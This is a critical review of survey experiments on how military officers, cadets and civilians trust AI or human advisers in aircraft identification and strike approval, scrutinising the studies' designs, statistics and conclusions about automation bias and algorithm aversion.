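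Officers' comments support the general direction of these findings. One distrusted any autonomous system without human oversight, and another insisted that AI should never make the final decision to go ahead. A third accepted that AI was a big part of the future but would never fully trust it however good it became, which is close to declaring algorithm aversion.

### From a military technology to advice

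Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI used for strategic-level decision-making, in which leaders debate whether to use force. In the earlier Modern War Institute article, he presented the same survey, with some of the same comments from officers, as evidence about trust on the battlefield. The prompt described Army forces using a new technology, and the profiles mentioned aerial platforms and strikes, so an officer could reasonably have pictured an armed drone throughout.

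Little of this applies to the officer in the air-defence post, whose software only advises her. The result on precision probably applies, and perhaps the result on regulation. The lower trust in fully autonomous systems does not, because a decision-support system (DSS) never has full autonomy. That result suggests that officers would rather have something like a DSS than an autonomous weapon, but it does not show how far they would trust the DSS's recommendations.

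The lack of a human adviser for comparison is a bigger problem. Average trust of 0.65 would suggest aversion to AI if the same officers gave a human intelligence cell 0.85, but a preference for AI if they gave it 0.50. The effects of individual features are just as ambiguous, because officers would surely also trust a human analyst more for being precise and less if the analyst's advice led to hundreds of civilian deaths. Some of these preferences may be specific to AI, while others may apply to any adviser.

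The profiles also didn't state whether the system could explain its output, although Lushenko writes that people who use opaque "black box" systems must take a leap of faith. Officers who cared about this had to guess. If they assumed that a system with maximum precision had also been well tested and could explain its results, part of the +0.11 for precision came from those assumptions.

Lushenko says his findings contradict earlier claims that service members defer uncritically to machines. The findings show that officers distinguish between AI systems when they are given a list of features and are not facing an enemy. But the experiment could not test for automation bias, because no participant received a recommendation. Lushenko accepts that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

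### Do the attitudes carry across levels of war?

Lushenko anticipates part of this objection. He argues that officers' attitudes are probably "scalable", meaning that they apply to tactics, campaign planning and strategy. Senior officers have to turn tactical operations into plans that serve a strategic aim, such as deterring an enemy or ending a war, so they may use the same criteria for AI at every level. He also cites research on British officers. He writes that scholars who disagree can test the claim by adding scenarios about strategic deliberation to his survey.

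*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate survey experiment at the same two colleges in the same month. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to one of five groups. Four groups each read about an AI system that supported either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a baseline scenario that specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight. All the officers rated their trust in the system and their support for it from one to five.

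Of the four combinations, "centaur" warfare has humans directing machines on the battlefield, and "minotaur" warfare has machines directing humans. In "mosaic" warfare, humans stay in charge while algorithms help with strategy, and in "singleton" warfare the machine is effectively the general. The table gives the changes Lushenko highlights, measured against the baseline group.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
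|---|---|---|
| **Tactical decisions** | Centaur | Minotaur: support up about 6.5% |
| **Strategic decisions** | Mosaic: trust down 10.5% | Singleton: trust down 18.8%, support down 18.3% |

Mosaic warfare is the closest of the four to advice in a war room. A human supervises while software predicts enemy actions and suggests strategies. Officers trusted it more than singleton warfare, which agrees with the conjoint result on autonomy, but less than the baseline system. If a survey doesn't specify the level of decision, its average may therefore overstate officers' trust in strategic advice from AI.

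Precision could raise trust by the same amount in tactical and strategic decisions, even if officers trust AI less in strategic ones. The evidence on human control is mixed. At the strategic level, officers trusted AI more when it was under human oversight, but at the tactical level they gave the most support to the system under machine oversight. What officers want from AI seems to depend on the level of the decision, as Lushenko concluded in 2023.

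The British evidence is weaker than Lushenko suggests. He cites Miron and colleagues for the claim that senior British officers use similar criteria for AI in tactical, operational and strategic decisions. But in *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, Miron, Sattler and colleagues (2025) studied human augmentation, the use of science or technology to push a person's physical or mental performance beyond its normal limits. They examined ethical principles they had proposed for the practice, such as necessity, informed consent, and transparency and accountability. Some of these matter for AI too, but an officer's willingness to have her own body or mind enhanced is different from her willingness to trust a program that identifies an aircraft as hostile.

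### Support without trust

Officers in the 2023 survey also supported minotaur warfare significantly more than they trusted it, which makes their trust ratings harder to interpret. Lushenko suggests that they feel obliged to accept forms of war that go against their own preferences, because senior leaders believe that faster targeting will decide future wars. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, an Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko says that military culture has taught senior officers to support capabilities they don't trust.

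If he is right, an officer who reports low trust in a system may still rely on it when her commander expects her to use it and the neighbouring unit already has it. Surveys about other attitudes have the same limitation. Turunen and Keinonen asked students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course, in 2023 and again in 2025, about the ethical acceptability of AI and cyber power in war. An officer could find both acceptable and still think a particular program is useless.

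Lushenko also found that more educated officers trusted AI less, while officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow trusted it more. The second finding can be true even though the list of other adopters had no clear effect in the conjoint. Enthusiasts for AI may be more likely to believe in an arms race, and telling sceptics that Russia has bought a system need not make them trust AI more.

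### Cadets and ground controllers

In November 2023 Lushenko extended the conjoint survey to cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers. Nearly 500 completed it, about five times as many as at the war colleges. According to his Modern War Institute article, the cadets trusted the AI systems more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission.

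That preference is worrying if it carries over to real systems, since lower accuracy here means more misidentified targets. It may partly come from the survey design. The computer randomly assigned each system's precision and its contribution to the mission separately, so cadets saw systems that often misidentified targets but still contributed a great deal to winning the war. In practice, frequent misidentification would usually reduce a system's contribution. Cadets who took the stated contribution at face value were following the instructions.

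It isn't clear that age is the cause of such a gap, although the usual explanation is that young people grew up with computers. Cadets also have less rank and experience than colonels, and most have never had to deal with the results of a bad identification. In his 2026 article, Lushenko cites a survey in which people born between 1997 and 2007 were sceptical of AI, which does not fit the usual explanation. In the podcast with Lushenko and colleagues, the philosopher Robert Sparrow warns against deferring to the young on this subject. He says familiarity can bring understanding but can also make people stop noticing real problems.

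Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) questions the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI in future wars. On the podcast, Lushenko says that training could raise cadets' trust in minotaur warfare to about the level of their present trust in AI for strategic decisions, which implies that they now trust the strategic uses more. The senior officers had the least trust in a strategic use, the machine as general, so the two groups may disagree about where AI belongs as well as how far to trust it.

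Older research by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, published in 2017 and at greater length in 2019, did compare a machine with a more human alternative. They studied American troops who coordinate air support with ground forces. According to the Modern War Institute article, these troops preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the findings.

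Human crews flew the drones of that period remotely and made the targeting decisions, so the troops were choosing between a pilot overhead and one far away. They may have thought that a pilot in the aircraft sees more, or felt better with someone nearby. Their distrust of drones was therefore not necessarily distrust of algorithms. The same confusion could affect research on AI advice. An officer who prefers the analyst in the next room to a program may do so because she can see and question the analyst.

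### Trust in the system and trust in the operator

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025), which Lushenko cites, reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public, not military personnel. The experiments varied how far a human or a machine controlled a system. The degree of autonomy had little effect on the public's trust in the system's reliability. As the machine became more autonomous, people reported less interpersonal trust and placed less blame on the military operator when a mistake killed civilians.

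The war college officers, by contrast, trusted fully autonomous systems less than those under shared control. Officers may differ from civilians, for instance because they would have to answer for a mistake. The questions also differed, since Zwald and colleagues asked about reliability and interpersonal trust separately, while the war college survey had a single trust rating. An officer who thought an autonomous system would work well, but disliked having no person responsible for it, could express that dislike only by lowering that rating.

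Any attempt to match trust to reliability has to consider why an officer distrusts a system. Test results may change her mind if she doubts that it works, but they won't if she objects to the absence of a responsible person, and there is no reason they should.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published conjoint study in which officers compare AI advisers with human ones, or systems that give reasons with systems that don't. Such a study would not be difficult to design. The prompt could describe the air-defence post and an unidentified aircraft. Each profile could then give the source of the advice (software, an experienced analyst or a trainee), the source's past accuracy as a percentage, and whether the advice came with reasons. If about 90 officers each rated nine profiles, the study would again produce over 800 ratings, enough to detect a penalty for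 software as large as the one for full autonomy.

Such a survey would still measure only stated trust. The closest existing evidence on the source of advice comes from the West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues, in which cadets had to decide what to do with the advice. The experiment was not a conjoint, so it cannot show how much one feature matters relative to another.

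## Identical advice labelled as coming from an AI or from a human analyst

West Point cadets changed their identification of an aircraft about as often on the advice of an AI as on that of a human analyst. Whether the adviser had been extensively tested mattered more to them. The cadets completed the task in 2025, using a design that Horowitz and Kahn had created for the general public.

### One round of the task

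Participants first learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They then practise on five clear images without a time limit and find out after each one whether they were right. The researchers use the practice scores to measure each participant's skill, and the scores also give participants some idea of their own skill.

In each of ten timed rounds, she then has either 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether a partly obscured aircraft belongs to her own country's military or to an adversary. In the first five rounds, she can still identify it by comparing the image with the guide. In the last five, one of the three features is completely hidden, so she sometimes cannot be certain.

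After her first answer, a "team member" offers a recommendation. In one version, a human analyst has identified the airplane as friendly and is "still undergoing testing and being trained to identify airplanes under these conditions". In another, the analyst has already undergone extensive testing and training. The AI versions use the same wording but replace the analyst with an AI algorithm. She is then reminded on screen of her first answer and asked for a final one.

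The computer varies the source of the advice, what participants are told about its testing, and whether the advice is correct, which makes eight conditions. In a ninth condition, participants learn that their team could not reach them, so their first answer stands.

| Adviser | Stated testing | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human analyst** | Still in testing | Condition 1 | Condition 5 |
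| **Human analyst** | Extensively tested | Condition 2 | Condition 6 |
| **AI algorithm** | Still in testing | Condition 3 | Condition 7 |
| **AI algorithm** | Extensively tested | Condition 4 | Condition 8 |
| **None** | | Condition 9 | Condition 9 |

The adviser's label changes from round to round for the same participant, who may notice this and guess what the researchers are testing.

The computer assigned right or wrong advice independently of the adviser's label, including its stated level of testing, and the published shares of rounds are consistent with all nine conditions being equally likely. An "extensively tested" adviser was therefore right about half the time, no more often than one still in testing. Anyone who knew this would have done best to ignore both advisers, but the participants didn't know it and received feedback only during practice.

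A face-matching experiment supports the concern that people rely less on advice when they have to answer first. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje tested AI advice that appeared only on request or only when it contradicted the person's own decision. Delaying and restricting the advice reduced over-reliance, but people also disregarded correct advice more often.

### The public and the knowledge curve

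Horowitz and Kahn ran the survey in 2022 with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. They published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in March 2024. Participants changed 23% of their identifications after receiving advice.

Horowitz and Kahn based their main hypothesis on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They expected people with no background in AI to be wary of its advice, people with a little to rely on it too much, and people with a lot to fall somewhere between. To measure that background, they combined three components into an index from 0 to 1. A two-question quiz tested knowledge, a question about exposure to the topic measured familiarity, and questions about programming and everyday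 applications measured experience.

The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose and then fell on every measure.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity** | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| **Knowledge** | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| **Experience** | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **Combined index** | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn read this as a curve of automation bias, but the table counts every switch, including switches to the right answer. Someone who switches 25% of the time may be using the advice better than someone who switches 16% of the time. Participants with low practice scores provide better evidence for their theory. Among the cases in which AI advice led these participants either to correct a mistake or to abandon a right answer, the share of corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background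 increased, so in this group knowledge of AI went with better use of its advice.

The downward end of the curve also looks weaker than the table suggests. The published model for the combined index *x* has this form:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

The curve peaks where *x* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. If the chance of switching is 20% when *x* is 0, the formula gives 25% at the peak and 16% when *x* is 1, which matches the reported figures. But the summary statistics show that no participant scored above 0.86, where the formula gives about 19%, so the 16% appears to describe a hypothetical participant with a perfect score. On this model, the most knowledgeable participants switched about as often as the least knowledgeable. Few participants scored near the top of the scale, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

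The curve also comes from models that use only the rounds with AI advice, so it may reflect that people with moderate knowledge of AI are more open to advice of any kind. Ruling that out would require showing that the curve for human advice is different.

### What the public made of the two labels

The public switched more often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to a half-trained analyst, who might be very prone to mistakes. Averaging over both levels of testing would partly hide this pattern, which is one reason to be careful with simple claims that people prefer AI advice or human advice.

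Labelling the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points when the adviser was an AI and 1.6 points when it was human. These effects are small, given that testing should be the most useful information on the screen. In the AI rounds, the increase came mostly from people whose general trust in AI was above the median. For the others, the label mattered less than their existing views of AI. If officers behave the same way, a good test report will mainly persuade those who were already willing to use the system.

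People who had done well in practice relied less on the AI. Participants with no correct practice answers switched their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, while those with five out of five switched 18% of the time. The rate stayed steady across practice scores, at around 24%, only for the extensively tested human analyst. Participants with perfect scores followed the extensively tested AI about 20% of the time, so they gave the human's advice somewhat more weight even though both were described as having the same testing.

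That comparison is less informative because a perfect score did not reliably indicate skill. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice images right, while guessing would average 2.5, and one guesser in 32 would get all five right. Many of the high scorers must have been lucky, and most of the other participants could barely do the task even with clear images and unlimited time.

### Cadets and the testing label

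In 2025 the same two researchers, joined by a colleague at West Point, gave the task to 236 cadets. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table gives the switching rates from the West Point study's main analysis.

| Adviser | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| **Human analyst** | 6.1% | 11.1% |
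| **Extensively tested** | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| **Still in testing** | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets followed an extensively tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing. No other difference within either group was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the cadets had what West Point calls "justified confidence", meaning their expectations of a system matched its real accuracy.

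The response to testing is the most secure finding in the study. The computer assigned the testing label at random to the same cadets, so differences between cadets and civilians cannot explain it. But calling the response "justified" goes too far, because in this experiment the sentence about testing was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The cadets' behaviour would be sensible in an army whose test reports were honest and relevant to the conditions of the day. It would also make them easy to mislead if someone exaggerated the testing, because the task didn't reward cadets for noticing that an adviser described as well tested kept making mistakes.

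The evidence that the source made no difference is less precise. Cadets received AI advice and human advice in about 1,040 rounds each. At that sample size, the gap of 0.4 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 2 points either way, and somewhat more because each cadet answered ten times. The AI label could therefore have raised the cadets' rate of switching by more than a third, or lowered it by about a quarter, without the study detecting it. The human analyst was also just a line of text, so cadets could not question him as an officer could question a real analyst.

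In the study's descriptive tables, cadets switched in 14% of advised rounds and the young public in 23%, about double the 6.5% and 11.6% in the main text. This may be because the researchers divided the switches for each kind of adviser by all advised rounds, instead of only the rounds with that adviser. The rates for AI and human advice would then add up to the overall rate. They do for the public (12.1% + 11.1% = 23.2%), but the cadets' rates add up to only 12.6% (6.5% + 6.1%), so the explanation fits them less well. If it is right, the cadets' true rates were closer to 17% for extensively tested advisers and 9% for those still in testing, but the ratio between the two would be the same.

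### How often cadets accepted wrong advice

The researchers measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the image. They counted each time a participant switched to follow wrong AI advice. This happened in 3.9% of the cadets' rounds with AI advice and 9.0% of the young public's. A regression in the same study estimated the probabilities at 8.3% and 18.2%, respectively.

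Both pairs of figures describe the same behaviour but use different denominators. The lower pair uses all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. Cadets made 20 such errors in 516 rounds, or 3.9%. The regression uses only rounds with wrong advice, which should have been about half of the 516, and 20 errors in 258 rounds is 7.8%. For the public, 143 errors in about 796 such rounds is 18.0%. The remaining small differences come from the regression's adjustments for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, and from participants with missing answers.

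The higher pair is more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often a wrong recommendation will get past the person checking it. But it still understates the risk, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. If first answers in the easier rounds were as accurate as those given during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 of the cadets' rounds and 414 of the public's. On that assumption, cadets gave up a right answer in about 10% of those rounds, and the public in about 35%. These figures are rough because time pressure probably lowered accuracy, but the cadets' advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest.

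The researchers did not publish the same count for wrong advice from the human analyst. Cadets might have accepted that advice just as often, in which case the 20 errors show a general willingness to take advice and have little to do with automation. The overall switching rates for AI and human advice suggest this, but they combine good and bad advice.

The analysis also does not separate wrong "enemy" advice from wrong "friendly" advice, although an officer might guard against one much more carefully than the other.

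### Doubts about the aversion figure

The study defines algorithm aversion as rejecting correct AI advice, and reports it in 44.4% of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice and 45.1% of the public's. The researchers conclude that cadets were as averse to algorithms as the public, and that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Based on the counts, these percentages appear to include many participants who already agreed with the AI.

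This is an inference, since the study does not break the figure down. The inference assumes that half the advice was right and that first answers were as accurate as practice answers.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| **All rounds** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Advice was right (estimated)** | 258 | 796 |
| **Advice was right and so was the first answer (estimated)** | 199 | 414 |
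| **Advice was right but the first answer was wrong (estimated)** | 59 | 382 |
| **Rounds the study counts as aversion** | 229 | 718 |

A participant can reject right advice only if her first answer was wrong. Cadets had about 59 opportunities to reject right advice, yet the study counts 229 rejections. If all of these were real, the cadets must have misidentified at least 89% of the aircraft at first, even though they could have got half right by guessing. The obvious explanation is that the study counted a cadet as rejecting the AI's advice when she had identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept her own.

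By these estimates, real aversion was at most 59 / 516 = 11% for cadets and 382 / 1,592 = 24% for the public, even if nobody accepted any corrections. Time pressure could have made the cadets less accurate than they were in practice. If they were right only 60% of the time, their maximum would rise to 20%, still less than half the reported figure.

The claim that participants resisted right advice more than they accepted wrong advice has the same problem. Participants who agreed with the AI from the start seem to count as averse when it was right but not as biased when it was wrong, which would tilt the comparison toward aversion even if nobody changed an answer. The researchers conclude from the two results that armies may need separate remedies for bias and aversion. That may well be good advice, but it needs evidence that the cadets were as averse as the public.

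The counts don't allow a reliable estimate of how averse the cadets were. Subtracting the 718 cases from the public's estimated 796 rounds with right advice leaves only 78 in which people switched to a right answer, compared with 143 in which they switched to a wrong one. It is hard to believe that people resisted good advice more often than bad. Either the advice did not divide evenly between right and wrong, or the researchers used a coding rule they don't describe. They acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Publishing separate results for the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer would settle most of these doubts.

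### Did training make the difference?

The researchers think that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets resist wrong advice. This is reasonable, because West Point had made humans and machines its academic theme for 2024–25, and the cadets scored almost twice as high as the young public on knowledge of AI. But the study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, and its two groups differed in many other ways.

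| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| **Year of survey** | 2025 | 2022 |
| **Where they came from** | West Point | Nine countries |
| **Women** | 28% | 57% |
| **Education in science or engineering** | 59% | 36% |
| **Correct practice answers** | 77% | 52% |
| **AI background index (0–1)** | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The researchers defend the comparison across three years by arguing that recognising the shape of a wing does not depend on technology, that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, and that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups. The first argument is sound, but it concerns only the task. People's opinions of an AI adviser could have changed a great deal, since OpenAI released ChatGPT after the public had taken the survey. The researchers themselves say elsewhere in the study that some of the cadets' higher AI scores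 are undoubtedly due to greater exposure since 2022.

The difference in country also matters, because attitudes to AI vary between countries. A 2025 sample of American students would have removed both problems and been cheap to collect.

Sex is a weaker explanation. In the 2022 survey, women switched about 3.5 percentage points more often than men after AI advice. The two groups differ by 29 points in their share of women, which would account for only about one point of the nine-point gap between 14% and 23%.

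Skill is a more serious alternative explanation for the gap. People who can identify the aircraft need advice less and are more likely to notice when it is wrong. The young public averaged 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, so it would make sense for most of them to accept any help. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but that adjustment cannot remove much of the effect of skill. A score based on five images is a crude measure of skill, and among people who are mostly guessing it measures luck.

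Low practice scores could also mean that people weren't trying. A participant who clicks at random will change half of her answers, whatever the advice. When the advice is wrong, she will appear to follow it 25% of the time, because half of her first answers are right and she changes half of those. The young public followed wrong advice 18% of the time. If one person in five clicked at random and the rest switched as often as the cadets, the public's overall switching rate would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 14%, or about 21%. That would account for about seven of the nine points between the two groups. The study has no direct evidence that this happened. Researchers could have checked by letting participants revise their answers in the rounds without advice.

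The study's own regression also gives little support to the explanation based on AI education. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people with a stronger AI background should have made fewer errors, but background had no significant effect. The regression tested only for a straight-line relationship, so it does not rule out the curve from 2022. The researchers write that cadets start further along that curve, towards good calibration, but the evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. The cadets' average of 0.41 is beyond the peak in Horowitz and Kahn's raw averages, which is close to 0.2, but almost exactly at the peak of about 0.42 in their fitted model. The two studies also weight the parts of the index slightly differently.

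The cadets may have been careful with AI because of attitudes they already held, rather than because of their courses. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Existing attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, and sceptics caught more of the AI's errors. Neither a bonus payment nor the accuracy of the early suggestions made a meaningful difference, according to the version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*.

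The cadets were clearly more sceptical than the young public on one question, whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans. Among the young public, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. This difference does not show in the overall trust scale, which combines that question with others on which the cadets were more positive, such as whether AI is exciting. This may be why the scale did not predict errors in the West Point regression, although the attitudes in *Bias in the Loop* did.

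West Point cadets may also have been more careful than their peers before they arrived, because they chose a military academy and were admitted to it. Comparing first-year with final-year cadets would help separate the effect of selection from that of education. A better test would be to randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI errors, then give everyone the aircraft task.

In their results, the researchers say the causal mechanism is beyond the scope of the study, but in their conclusion they treat the findings as a sign that training can reduce such biases. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) had already recommended training, along with better design and processes, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, after examining Tesla's Autopilot, accidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. Those cases give armies some reason to train people about automation errors,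 whether or not training explains the difference between cadets and civilians.

Defense One put the training explanation in its May 2026 headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*. The article describes the adviser as a chatbot and reports that cadets were more likely to look at the tool's "confidence indicators". In the study, the adviser was a one-line recommendation, and the indicator was the sentence about testing, which the researchers also attached to the human analyst. The article also says that 79.5% of cadets found AI exciting, but that figure is the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed, so the share who found it exciting was probably higher.

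Horowitz's comments to Defense One were more cautious than the headline. He said the study suggests training "could be effective" in reducing automation bias, and that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military today.

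## Approving strikes on the word of an AI system or an intelligence officer

Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when an intelligence officer recommended it than when an AI system did. The West Point cadets, by contrast, had followed both sources about equally often. The gap among the Israelis was larger when a strike put more civilians at risk, and it shrank or disappeared when participants saw more of the information behind the recommendation. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky published these results in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). Their two experiments had 2,015 participants in total, several times as many as any of the American surveys of officers and cadets.

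### A working copy of a targeting system

Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system (DSS) used in real targeting, whereas most experiments on military AI only describe the software in a sentence or two. Participants assessed intelligence about a target, supplied by either AI or human analysts, and decided whether to approve the strike. The researchers also measured how certain participants were of their decisions.

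Shereshevsky (2026) summarises the main result in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He gives the direction of the effects but no approval rates, so readers cannot tell from his summary whether the AI label stopped one strike in three or one in thirty. He also mentions a gap "between the groups", which suggests that different people judged the two kinds of intelligence.

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project page from before the experiments, leaves open whether participants would favor AI or human analysts. They might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because they worry about AI's limits and about who would be accountable for its errors. A project page is weaker evidence than a registered prediction, but it makes it less likely that the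 researchers set out to find aversion to AI.

A realistic screen makes the task more like the real one, but it also complicates the comparison. If the AI's intelligence appears in a polished interface and the officer's in a plain written report, participants may be reacting to the format as well as the source.

### Why civilian risk could widen the gap

One possible reason is that a commander can't share the blame with software, and this matters more to her when a strike may kill more civilians. She may also doubt that software would notice if a family had moved into the building the week before.

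A fixed difference in believed accuracy could also produce the pattern, even if the commander's distrust of AI never changes. Suppose she approves a strike only when

*p* > *C* / *V*

where *p* is the chance that the target is genuine, *C* is the expected civilian harm, and *V* is the military value of hitting a genuine target, measured on the same scale as the harm. The law does not use such a formula. It prohibits civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage and leaves commanders broad discretion. But the formula shows how the stakes change the effect of a small doubt.

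Suppose an officer deciding whether to approve a strike believes the analyst is right 90% of the time and the AI 80% of the time. If the expected harm is 30% of the target's value, she approves the strike whichever of them recommends it. If the expected harm is 85%, she approves it only if the analyst recommends it. She trusts the AI less than the analyst in both cases, but this affects her decision only in the second.

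The size of the change also depends on how researchers measure it. These approval rates are invented:

| | Human officer | AI system | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Few civilians at risk** | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| **Many civilians at risk** | 60% | 42% | 18 points |

The gap more than triples in percentage points, but the AI label has about the same effect on the odds of approval at both levels of risk. It roughly halves them, from 19 to 9 in the first row and from 1.5 to 0.72 in the second. Halving the odds lowers approval by fewer points when almost everyone approves, as with the low-risk strike. Percentage points matter more to a commander because they correspond to the number of strikes approved, but a wider gap in points is weak evidence that people become more suspicious of AI as the stakes rise.

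### Did more information remove the gap or reduce it?

Schneier (2026) reprinted the abstract in *AI for Military Support*, a post on his security blog. According to a commenter who had read the article, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three points of source data to the strike scenarios.

According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Shereshevsky, a co-author, writes that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap. The reader's summary, that the preference for human analysts decreased, is closer to the abstract.

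The abstract's claim is safer, because an experiment can easily miss a gap that still exists. If the researchers divided the participants evenly between the two experiments and then between the two sources, each group contained about 500 people. If each person also made one decision and about half approved, the gap in each experiment would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. A remaining gap of 4 points would then be hard to distinguish from no gap. Measuring the gap to within 3 points would take more than 2,100 people per group, which is more than the two experiments had in total.

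Showing that the gap shrank requires a test comparing its size in the two experiments. If the gap were 10 points in the first experiment and 4 in the second, only the first would be statistically significant. But the 6-point drop would have a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so chance could explain it.

The two experiments are also hard to compare because their participants may have differed. Those in the second might have been more comfortable with technology, or might have answered after a month of different news from the front. Random assignment would make the AI and human groups within each experiment alike, but it would not remove differences between the experiments. The researchers could have avoided the problem by running a single experiment and randomly giving half the participants the source data.

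Even if the gap did close, the additional information need not have increased anyone's willingness to act on AI advice. These figures are also invented:

| | Human officer | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Without source data** | 60% | 50% |
| **With source data, if trust in AI rises** | 60% | 60% |
| **With source data, if trust in the officer falls** | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows both have a gap of zero, but an army would draw opposite lessons from them. In one, the source data leads people to approve more strikes on AI advice. In the other, it makes them as careful with the intelligence officer's advice as they already were with the AI's. The abstract's phrase about more thoughtful evaluation fits either case. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the gap alone, so the approval rate for each source matters more.

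### Evidence about the target and explanations of the algorithm

Three points of source data may not strictly be an explanation of the AI. For example, a system that marks a building as a command post could show the commander an intercepted call, a drone image and an informant's report. These are evidence about the building, and she could assess them the same way if an analyst had presented them. An explanation of the algorithm would show her how much each item contributed to the result, or what would have changed it.

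Judging by the reader's description, participants in the experiment received something closer to evidence, which would also explain why the gap narrowed. People who have only a conclusion must rely on what they think of its source, but the source matters less once they can judge the evidence. The same would be true of two human advisers. The experiment therefore better supports showing commanders the underlying intelligence than explaining algorithms to them.

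Source data can mislead if the system selects what to display. Another commenter on Schneier's blog, who wrote that he had worked with analysts, asked how a person shown some of the inputs can know whether there are others. If the system holds ten reports on a building, including three that describe it as a clinic, but shows a commander only the three most incriminating, she will think she is better informed than she is. A human analyst can also omit reports, but she can ask him what he left out.

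To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign participants to see the recommendation alone, with the evidence for it, with an account of how the adviser reached it, or with both. They would need to do this for both the AI and the human officer. They would also need to include some wrong recommendations to test whether the added information improves participants' decisions or just changes how often they approve strikes.

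### When is rejecting AI advice a mistake?

The authors call the preference for human intelligence "algorithmic aversion", which implies an error. But approving fewer strikes on AI advice is an error only if that advice is at least as good as the human's. In the Pentagon's 2024 data, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven did. An officer who approved fewer strikes on Maven's advice than on an analyst's would have been responding correctly to that difference in accuracy.

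Accuracy figures can be hard to apply to a particular strike. Fortune (2024) relayed claims from Israeli intelligence sources about Lavender, a program that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 based on how closely they resembled known militants. Its training data included some civil defence workers. Israeli intelligence reportedly knew that it was only 90% accurate at identifying militants, and its list at one point included as many as 37,000 people.

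If 90% accuracy means that nine out of ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not. But it could mean that the program correctly classified 90% of militants and 90% of everyone else, which would be far worse. If 20 people in a population of 1,000 were militants, such a program would flag 18 of them and 98 of the 980 others. Only about 16% of the 116 people flagged would be militants, so a commander would be right to refuse most of those recommendations.

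People can also reject AI advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from a dislike of choosing an algorithm in itself. If a commander prefers an analyst because she thinks the software makes more mistakes, good test results should change her mind. A commander who dislikes choosing an algorithm would pick the analyst even if she knew the two were equally accurate.

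Even the second kind isn't always irrational. An analyst is easier to question than software, and his mistakes may do less damage. If he misreads one photograph, he endangers the people near one target, while a flaw in software could recur in thousands of recommendations before anybody notices. An analyst and a program with the same average accuracy can therefore pose different risks to an army, although this is more a reason to limit and monitor the software than to reject a particular piece of advice.

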